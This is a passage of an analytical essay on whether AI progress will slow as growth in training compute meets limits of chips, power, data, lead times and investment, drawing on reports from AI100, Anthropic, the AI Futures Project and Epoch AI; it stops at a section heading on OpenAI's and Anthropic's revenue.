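Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), came out in November. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, describes the findings of the 12-person panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase of progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

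This supports the view that progress will continue by other means, but it doesn't forecast how fast. In *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, Smith (2026) lists the panel's closing takeaway that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Whether the pace will continue is the point in dispute.

The next phase would still need compute, because a model that reasons for longer uses more of it on every question. Smaller models would partly offset this, since they need less compute for each word they produce, but only better algorithms reduce the need for compute without some other drawback.

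### Do the factors keep growing, or only stay high?

Commercial value, talent and tools could all remain after a scaling limit but stop increasing. That might not be enough to keep progress above the baseline, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. They would also have to make up for the loss of the compute growth that earlier researchers had.

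A rough calculation with the growth rates already given shows how much. Suppose spending on compute stops rising and price-performance improves by 1.4x a year, as Nesov assumes. To match an earlier pace of growth in effective compute, algorithmic progress has to make up the difference:

| Baseline | Yearly growth of training compute at the time | Yearly algorithmic gain needed, relative to that period |
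|---|---|---|
| Before about 2010 | 1.5x | 1.1 times |
| 2010s, most systems | 4x | 2.9 times |
| Late 2015 to 2022, largest systems | 2.3x | 1.6 times |
| 2022 to 2024, largest training systems | 3.7x | 2.6 times |

If methods were improving by 3x a year just before 2024, they would have to improve by about 8x a year after the limit to keep up the same pace, or three doublings a year instead of 1.6. Matching the pace before 2010 would take little more than the algorithmic progress of that time, which should be manageable for a much larger field unless ideas have become far harder to find. Commercial value can reduce the improvement needed. If revenue allowed spending on compute to rise by 30% a year, the 2.6 in the last row would fall to 2.0.

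Figures on the growth of AI tools and talent are mixed. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, citing Stanford's index, reports that GitHub, a code-sharing site, hosts 5.6 million open-source AI projects, and that uploads to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have tripled since 2023. But the flow of AI talent into the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The uploads may include little that helps research, and migration to one country doesn't show how many people enter the field worldwide.

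### Do the factors depend on scaling?

The argument also fails if the three factors exist largely because scaling has worked. For commercial value, this depends largely on whether customers are paying for what AI does now or for what they hope it will do. *The CEO's of Broadcom and Intel Say the Quiet Part out Loud* (Richter, 2026) reports that Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, said in October 2026 that businesses were "wasting money" on AI as they experimented with it. Richter adds that demand for computing infrastructure could slow if models stopped improving much. The AI100 panel also finds that AI "is not yet paying its way", with no visible effect on economic statistics or companies' returns.

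Narayanan and colleagues argue that products lag far behind what models can do, partly because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to work unsupervised. The web's technology was mostly in place by the mid-1990s, but developers took another one to two decades to realize its potential. Narayanan and colleagues thought it might take a decade or more to make full use of even the models of 2024. If they are right, AI revenue could grow for years after models stop improving. Companies would still have to choose to spend that revenue on research, when better products might be a safer investment.

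Talent depends on scaling in two ways. High salaries and quick results have helped draw people in, and both could disappear in a slowdown. Those who stayed would still need compute for their experiments. Tools are the most durable of the three, since existing software continues to work when budgets shrink. But if phdead was right that software was not what held research back, tools may also add the least.

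## The cases for no slowdown and for a collapse

Some people think the floor argument is too cautious, because AI systems will take over enough of the research to make up for slower compute growth. Others think it is too hopeful, because money, talent and tools all depend on investors who expect rapid progress.

### AI systems as additional researchers

To do more research, an AI company normally has to hire people or buy chips for experiments. If AI systems can do research themselves, the total research effort can keep rising after hiring and compute spending level off, because each better model is also better at research.

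Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) makes this argument from the company's experience. By their count, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopts, and it can run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. People are still better at research taste, which is the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

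One objection is that this judgment may matter most. Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. Even if Claude never develops good taste, they expect "compounding acceleration", because each person can direct far more work than before. They also think it may develop taste in time, since models have learned other skills they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

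"Compounding" seems too strong for the case where Claude lacks taste. Suppose that choosing directions is 5% of a researcher's work and Claude does the other 95% instantly. By Amdahl's law, research then goes 20 times as fast. That gain is enormous, but it happens only once, because the remaining 5% then limits the speed of research. The gains would keep compounding only if Claude also took over a growing share of the choosing. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law themselves and report that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

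Their reply also makes compute more important. If progress is mostly trial and error, it depends on how many trials a company can run. They acknowledge that experiments still require compute even when almost no human time is needed. Their argument is therefore stronger if researchers are scarce than if chips are.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because scaling stops improving models, because training cannot produce good judgment, or because chips or power run short. They think this unlikely, since every capability they can measure is still improving along the same curve. In the second, which they think is where the industry is heading, AI does most of the work and people set the direction. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends entirely on compute and on how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently.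 Even then, a compute limit would slow progress unless those efficiency gains offset it.

Anthropic has a financial interest in this forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published the essay. But the essay calls for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

### The AI Futures model

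The AI Futures Project, a research organization best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a mathematical model of how AI could speed up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the current version. A reader who discussed it with the team summarized its central equations, which in simplified form are:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

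research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

Software efficiency is accumulated algorithmic progress, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. The rate of experiments depends on both experimental compute and coding labor, whether human or AI. Neither can fully replace the other, so adding AI programmers helps less and less if compute stays the same. The size of this effect is very uncertain. With unlimited coding labor, research might be 2 to 201 times as fast, according to the reader's summary of the paper's 90% range.

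The model does not assume that compute and staff will keep growing at recent rates. Its authors see a significant chance that growth will slow soon because of limits on chips, investment, recruiting or energy. The AI Futures Project told another reader that growth in both inputs slows over time in the model. Growing compute therefore contributes much less to a forecast in which AI automates research in the late 2030s than to one in which it does so before 2030.

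The new model's median date for a superhuman coder, an AI far more productive than a leading company's whole programming staff, was about five years later than that of the model its developers had used for *AI 2027*. They attribute about one year of the difference to slower growth in compute and staff, and another to counting experimental compute, which the old model had left out. They attribute about two more years to expecting AI to contribute less to research before that point, and the rest to other changes in the estimates.

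Slower growth in inputs can also slow progress after AI has automated coding. One reader found that slightly changing a setting for the time-horizon trend lengthened the path from automated coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work) from 2.7 years to more than 4. A developer of the model suspected that the setting mattered mainly because it delayed automated coding until compute was growing more slowly. To check, the developer used several different settings to delay automated coding until around 2040, and the path took a little over four years each time. Another part of the model may have contributed, but the developer thought compute growth had the larger effect.

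Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, is not sure that later automation would mean slower progress afterwards. By then, companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute, which AI researchers could put to use all at once. His argument rests on how much compute exists, whereas the model's result depends more on how fast compute is growing.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added the time needed to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method, which makes very fast progress less likely. It kept the December 2025 projections for compute and staff, although one author, Brendan Halstead, had since come to expect more investment. Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. In November, the AI Futures Project titled its next update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

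Since August, these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they provide little information about what would happen if investors lost confidence.

### The condition for progress to sustain itself

Without more compute, progress can keep its pace only if each gain in research ability produces a further gain at least as large. In the model, better software makes AI a better researcher but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort needed to sustain the same growth rate. The pace then holds only if each doubling also makes AI at least twice as good at choosing and interpreting experiments.

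Small differences add up quickly. If AI takes one year to double the speed of research for the first time, the next four doublings could go very differently:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| takes 30% less time | 2.8 years |
| takes the same time | 5 years |
| takes 20% more time | 7.4 years |

The last row is the model's median case once AI has fully automated research, counting improvements in taste but not additional coding or compute. With these settings, progress does not sustain itself. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the first row.

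If the condition fails, long-run algorithmic progress in the equations is roughly proportional to the growth of compute and labor, so halving the growth of both eventually halves algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar result for compute, but their model assumes that software progress cannot sustain itself. Progress in the AI Futures model can still be very fast when the condition fails. The median simulation goes from automated coding to superintelligence in five years, partly because compute continues to grow.

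A third reader questioned whether taste could keep improving by itself. To this reader, taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments and that go out of date as the field moves on. If so, AI systems with a fixed supply of experimental compute would also be slower to improve their taste. Eli Lifland, another author, gives reasons to expect faster progress than the model shows. With a huge AI workforce, companies could switch to research that needs less compute. AI might also speed up chip design and production, an effect the model leaves out.

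In the floor argument, tools help human researchers. If AI does the research, tools and talent become the same thing, and the combination can keep growing after human hiring stops. The floor would then be much higher than the size of the human workforce suggests. But only a minority of the AI Futures simulations meet the condition for progress without a slowdown. The median case is closer to a high floor.

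### Why money, talent and tools might fall together

Pessimists reject the third step of the floor argument, which claims that investment, talent and tools will all remain after a scaling limit. Investors value AI companies largely for what they expect future models to earn. If models visibly stopped improving, a company that depended on outside money would have to raise it on worse terms or do without. It would order fewer chips, then hire fewer people and perhaps lay some off. Tools would be affected last, because fewer engineers would be left to improve them.

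Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned of this kind of crash. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, quotes him telling the Guardian that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution. Bengio said this could cause a financial crash, because many of the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace. However, he called a stall unlikely and expected progress to continue.

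Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, for instance because of bottlenecks in data or energy. They can equally imagine progress continuing at current rates or, if AI begins to speed up AI research, accelerating dramatically. A shortage of energy or data would cause a collapse only if investors also concluded that their money was no longer buying the progress they had expected.

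How strongly investors would react depends on what they think they are paying for. In an October 2025 blog post that Landymore quotes, David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people at mental work generally. Cahn's job gives him a financial interest in how investors value technology companies. If he is right, even steady profits from chatbots and coding assistants would disappoint investors.

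Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, disagrees. He thinks AI can justify the spending by changing advertising, search, software and social networks, and he compared the spending with the roughly $600 billion a year that the oil and gas industry spends. But by the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure at just five technology companies had reached an annual rate of about $920 billion. Evans may still be right that ordinary products can pay for a great deal of AI, but they now have to cover much more spending than when he made the comparison.

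AI companies also depend on one another. Landymore cites Nvidia, which pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. With deals like this, a loss of confidence in one company quickly reduces another's sales or funding.

The floor argument looks strongest if its three supports (investment, talent and tools) can fail only independently. If each had a 20% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be less than 1%. If they all depended on investors' confidence, that chance could be as high as 20%. These odds are invented to illustrate why having three supports adds little safety when all of them depend on the same source of money.

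After a funding crash, companies would keep their chips or sell them cheaply, and Google and Meta would still have profits from other products. Anthropic expects major changes in the economy even if models never improve again, because most businesses have hardly begun to use them.

Progress would fall below an earlier baseline only if research shrank along with the budgets. Suppose spending on training halves in one year while price-performance improves by the usual 1.4x, so training compute drops to 0.7 times its previous level. If methods still improve by 3x, effective compute more than doubles. If the cuts reduce the gain from methods to 1.3x, effective compute falls by about 9%, and companies cannot train a better model than the year before.

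### What would count against each view

A slowdown in compute growth within the next two or three years would be the clearest test of the no-slowdown view. If compute growth halved and progress slowed in proportion, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 7 points a year instead of 14, close to the pace of non-reasoning models. A lasting drop to that pace while AI did a growing share of the research would be strong evidence against the no-slowdown view. If the index instead kept rising by about 14 points a year, that would be evidence against the claim that progress must follow compute.

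If compute growth doesn't slow by then, a less direct test is whether progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. It should, unless new ideas are becoming harder to find at the same rate. The evidence so far is mixed. The index has stayed close to its trend while Claude's share of Anthropic's code has grown from a few percent to over 80%. But the company data that METR reviewed suggest that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled since October 2025.

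In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark progress would probably slow within a year or two, and said he would expect automation sooner if it did not. He would also move his forecast earlier if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, while Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter alone.

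Time horizons may soon become less useful as evidence. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have largely given up measuring them by 2027 because longer tasks are so expensive to create and to test on people. A reply to readers of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that a solid record of how much AI speeds up programming would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend.

The collapse view is harder to test because it only predicts what follows a visible stall. Continued growth would make a stall less likely, but it wouldn't show how investors would respond to one. Landymore writes that the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 revived talk of an AI wall and a bubble, and that Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November. Investment kept growing, but this is only a small hint of how investors would respond to a real stall, because the disappointment lasted only a few months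 and the index didn't show one.

A clear slowdown lasting a year or more would be much stronger evidence against a collapse if, during it, AI companies kept raising money and did not cut research staff or experimental compute. New funding and chip orders would be more informative than total spending, because companies commit to data centers well in advance and total spending can keep rising for some time after confidence falls. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

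## How near compute growth is to its limit

Forecasters have predicted an end to rapid compute growth several times since 2018. Most projected the trend at the time forward to the point where money, chips or data would run out. Enough time has passed to check the older forecasts and see what each one missed.

### The forecasts of 2018 and 2022

In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis better known as "AI and Compute", Amodei and Hernandez estimated that the compute behind well-known results had doubled every 3.4 months. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, or about tenfold a year. They thought this could continue for several more years. The largest training runs used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. Most neural-network compute also went to running finished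 models, so companies could move some of those chips to training. They expected cost to stop the trend eventually but gave no date. Carey (2018) soon replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth this fast would become unaffordable.

OpenAI was right that companies had plenty of room to spend more, and compute kept growing, but more slowly than the trend implied. Epoch AI later found that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024.

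*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates when cost would limit compute growth. It applies Google's prices for its AI chips to OpenAI's compute trend. At those prices, GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million to train. If the trend held, a single model would cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and about $13 billion, as much as finding the Higgs boson, by May 2023. By June 2026 it would cost more than the US economy produces in a year.

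Cheaper chips would have delayed the limit only slightly. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027, because when demand doubles every 3.4 months, halving the price of compute delays the limit by just 3.4 months.

Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. By the end of 2025, keeping up with the trend would require all of them, running for three years, to train one model. Even if the true number of chips were ten times higher, that date would be only a year later. The last obstacle they described was engineering. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so thousands of chips had to exchange results constantly, which could slow training. They expected the trend to break within two or three years and suspected it already had.

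CSET correctly predicted that growth in training compute would slow. Its trend line reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a training run in the autumn of 2022. xAI's Grok 4 used about that much compute and came out almost three years later. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, when the trend line was roughly ten thousand times higher. CSET's follow-up, *Summary of Scaling AI*, also noted the slower growth.

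But compute could still grow a great deal before reaching that limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 4 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained the same year, used about half that much compute, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020.

Lohn and Musser also misjudged what companies would do next. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet only 25-fold in six years, while the compute used by top models had grown 300,000-fold. They concluded that efficiency could not replace scaling, and expected researchers to turn to specialized systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, which probably cost only tens of thousands of dollars to train. They advised governments to attract talent instead of trying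 to outspend rivals on compute. Companies did hire and specialize, but mostly they raised their budgets, which phdead had also thought unlikely that year. In 2025 Lohn said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that "algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

### The "wall" of late 2024

The reports of late 2024 were about how much models gained from more compute, not how much compute was available. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, published that November, describes The Information's reporting on Orion, OpenAI's next large model. Altman had told staff in May that he expected it to be much better than the company's last flagship. When training finished, employees said it was better, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It might be no better than older models at programming, and it could cost more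 to run. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had added text written by other models, but this made Orion resemble those models.

In June 2024, Obsolete predicted a disappointing generation of models, partly because of the data shortage and partly because of rumors from inside the companies. It also listed what would follow from a real limit to scaling, starting with a collapse in investment. By November, its view was that only pretraining had stalled, and that reasoning models such as o1 might offer a way around the problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much compute this approach would need for harder problems, because OpenAI's charts for o1 gave no compute figures.

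OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That summer it released GPT-5, which used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The publication Transformer attributed the decrease to the supply of chips, although it had looked like an admission that scaling had ended.

Another hundredfold increase in training compute, like those between earlier GPT generations, would have brought GPT-5 to about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst who tracks AI companies' compute, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (graphics chips) at the start of 2025. A run that large would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and test research ideas. Josh You called giving up half of them "pretty irresponsible". He also thought it unrealistic for a company to expand its capacity tenfold every year, which it would have to do to increase training compute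 100 times every two years.

Reasoning training was also a much cheaper way to improve a model at the time. OpenAI could have waited another year for the chips to train a much larger GPT-5, but it was under pressure to release an improved model sooner.

The reports were therefore right that the next large model had disappointed, but they described a pause as a limit. The shortage soon eased. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the same run would have taken roughly a seventh of its capacity. It is less clear whether much larger pretraining runs are still worth their cost, and You did not expect one of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

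### Why each step takes longer than the last

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that compute growth will slow while money and chips are still available, because investors will have to wait longer and longer to see the results of their investments.

Investors pay for compute growth in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see how the resulting products sell before they pay for the next step. They do this because nobody knows how much a far larger AI system would earn, and building one a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, had already cost nearly $10 billion. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers did not take the figure seriously.

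They can judge the results only after the company has built the computing capacity, trained a model on it and put the model on sale. The wait depends on what the company has to build:

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
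| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Across the whole table, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

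Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, but the delay reaches five years because each step has to wait for the one before. A rough reconstruction gives the same date. It assumes that OpenAI increases its compute in steps of 2.2x and that the first step takes a year. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so it makes the next one about four months longer. The steps then take 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2 and 2.4 years, and OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars after about nine years instead of five. By the fourth step, its compute in dollars is growing by only about 1.5x a year.

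Epoch AI has several doubts about this forecast. Investors may not have to wait for a product if benchmarks become better at predicting what a model will earn. Builders can also work faster than the table assumes, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. A government could pay for a crash program, companies could apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually speed up construction. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Most of the essay uses a year per tenfold increase, but one passage near the end implies eight months and suggests it could be four. At four months, the reconstruction above gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2032.

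The argument applies to a company's total compute, not to what it uses for one model. When the essay came out, a company could still have increased its training compute 5x a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic. It finds that compute, data, chips and power can all keep growing at their recent pace until 2030, provided that investment also keeps growing. The largest models would then use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on hardware worth about $200 billion. An earlier Epoch AI study also left investment decisions largely aside and estimated the largest training run that each supply bottleneck would allow. Both studies estimate what suppliers could deliver to a customer who is willing to pay, whereas the lead-time argument is about how soon customers will be willing.

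### Compute growth since 2025

The leading companies have not slowed their compute growth so far. The lead-time forecast started from OpenAI's spending on compute, which had risen from about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts OpenAI's more recent growth at 3x a year and Anthropic's at 4x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

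Some construction is also ahead of the schedule in the essay. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2, today's largest site.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading companies' demand for them:

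| What is growing | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4x | 2023 to 2025 |
| Record for the largest single data center | 3.3x | since August 2024 |
| All AI computing power in the world | about 3x | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |

The last row is the best early indicator of a limit, because chips must be sold before anyone can use them. Sales growth has already slowed once, from an unsustainable rate of about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only mean that customers were between two generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips but had not yet reported any sales of them.

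AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million at the end of 2027. That implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. Companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, a total that had started lower than the forecast assumed but grown faster. If growth had stalled, the total would have been well below the forecast.

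Nobody outside the companies can say whether training compute is still growing 5x a year, because the companies no longer disclose enough about their models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on their leading models have been scarce since early 2025. In July 2026, the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, a model from July 2025. If compute had kept growing 5x a year, some company would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then, but no public estimate for a 2026 model confirms or rules this out. OpenAI's total computing power has grown enough to make such a run possible, but the company may have used the extra chips to serve customers or run experiments instead.

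The record for computing power at a single data center has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest site would have the computing power of about 5 million H100s in January 2028. Hyperion would be about three months behind that pace. Few other projects could close the gap, because a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and a company that started today would finish in late 2028. Judging by current plans, growth in the size of single sites should slow little before 2028 if builders keep to their schedules.

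### How much of the world's compute is left to take

Leading AI companies can grow faster than the chip industry as long as they take a growing share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta, the total was probably less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and programs for images, biology or robotics.

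These shares are uncertain, especially for companies that use their chips for many purposes. Google DeepMind, for instance, may have had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

The spare capacity resembles the overhang that phdead described in 2022, and companies can use it only once. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five. If Google, Meta and xAI grow as fast, the spare capacity runs out sooner.

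After that, the leading companies can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry that supplies them quadruples too. Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure on AI would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. This spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of the US economy, and two more doublings would bring it to about 12%. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

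Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it ran. If training compute grows 5x a year and the installed total grows 2.5x, that share doubles every year, and one run would need every chip in the world in a little over five years. Companies would have to stop increasing the share well before then, since they also need chips for their customers. This argument is stronger than the forecasts of 2018 and 2022 because it starts from a measured stock of chips. Lohn and Musser also projected a model that would need every chip in every data center, but they did so by extending a trend that no longer held.

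Training compute has also grown because runs last longer. According to Epoch AI, training time for leading models has risen by about 1.4x a year since 2020. A run of more than about nine months is probably not worthwhile, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x unless companies added chips even faster.

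### Chips, power, permits and data

Chips are currently the tightest constraint on compute growth. An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of very fast memory, which the manufacturer joins in a step called advanced packaging. In 2025, memory and packaging limited production more than processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is less serious than a processor shortage if manufacturers can expand memory and packaging capacity in less than the four to five years it takes to build a leading-edge processor factory.

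Customers want more compute than they can get. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand. Some of that money pays for power contracts, leases and maintenance rather than chips.

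The shortage is not yet a limit on growth, because supply is also rising quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. Companies also get more out of each chip. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x, while its raw computing power grew 2.6x. These efficiency gains mostly help with serving customers, but a company that needs fewer chips for that can use the rest for training.

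Power takes longer to expand. By July 2026 AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build. If construction starts only after a company has chosen a site, the plant will often be finished after the data center. Companies can avoid part of this delay by spreading a training run over several sites, so no single site has to supply all the electricity.

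Electricity is less of an obstacle worldwide than locally. Epoch AI projects that AI data centers could use a little over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030, about the same share that the International Energy Agency expects electric cars to use. But one data center can need as much power as a large city, all at the same place on the grid.

Opposition to data centers affects compute growth mainly by delaying construction. When residents block a permit, demand for compute remains, but the builder may have to move to another site and restart planning and grid connection. Approval can be slow even without opposition. US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to matter less under the current government. If opposition spread to most places with spare power, builders would have no quick alternative, and lead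 times would lengthen everywhere.

Forecasters disagree more about data than about any other constraint. Training datasets have grown about 2.7x a year, and Nesov expects new text to run short by 2028. Epoch AI thinks images, video and model-written text can fill the gap for at least a few years. Reasoning training helps because a model produces its own practice material when it attempts problems, so companies can use more compute without collecting much more text. But this works best where answers are easy to check, so a data shortage may slow progress in other subjects long before it slows chip purchases.

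Money does not seem to be the immediate limit either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches this view after examining how Anthropic finances its data centers.

### When growth is likely to slow, and by how much

Growth in the compute of leading models will probably slow noticeably between 2027 and 2031, most likely in 2028 or 2029. The range starts in 2027 because training runs reach their maximum useful length around then. OpenAI's power capacity, which tripled in both 2024 and 2025, would also grow more slowly, at about 2.5x a year, if it reached 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027. The range ends in 2031 because OpenAI and Anthropic would hold most of the world's AI compute by then if they kept growing at their present pace. Data centers already under construction make a sharp slowdown before 2028 unlikely unless investors cancel them. Nesov, Todd, and Whitfill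 and colleagues all arrived at dates near 2028 using other methods.

How much the growth of training compute slows depends on investment. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5x as much AI computing power each year. If both trends continue, the supply of new compute will grow about 2.5x a year, and the leading companies' training compute will eventually have to slow to that rate of growth. It would then double 1.3 times a year, compared with 2.3 times a year since 2020.

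If investment stops rising, growth in computing power slows further, but gradually. At recent rates, about 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. If companies keep their old chips running, flat spending on steadily better chips would make the total grow about 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second, then settle toward 1.5x a year. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a sudden halt in 2029.

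If better methods continue to multiply effective compute by 3 each year, slowing the growth of training compute from 5x to 2.5x a year would reduce the number of times effective compute doubles each year by about a quarter. Slowing it to 1.5x would reduce that number by about 44%, slightly more than the 40% that Nesov's growth rates give.

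## Whether revenue can keep investment going if models improve more slowly

AI companies pay for chips and researchers with revenue from customers and capital from investors. Customers pay to use existing models, while investors provide capital because they expect later models to earn much more. If models stopped improving, customers could keep paying for the existing ones, but investors would have less reason to put in more money.

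In 2026 investors supplied most of the money. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March, according to the German news report *ChatGPT-Gründer OpenAI will Umsatzsprung auf über 100 Milliarden Dollar* (2026), and expects about $35 billion from customers for the whole year. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months. In November it raised $107 billion through an initial public offering (IPO) and a private sale to six technology companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

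### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

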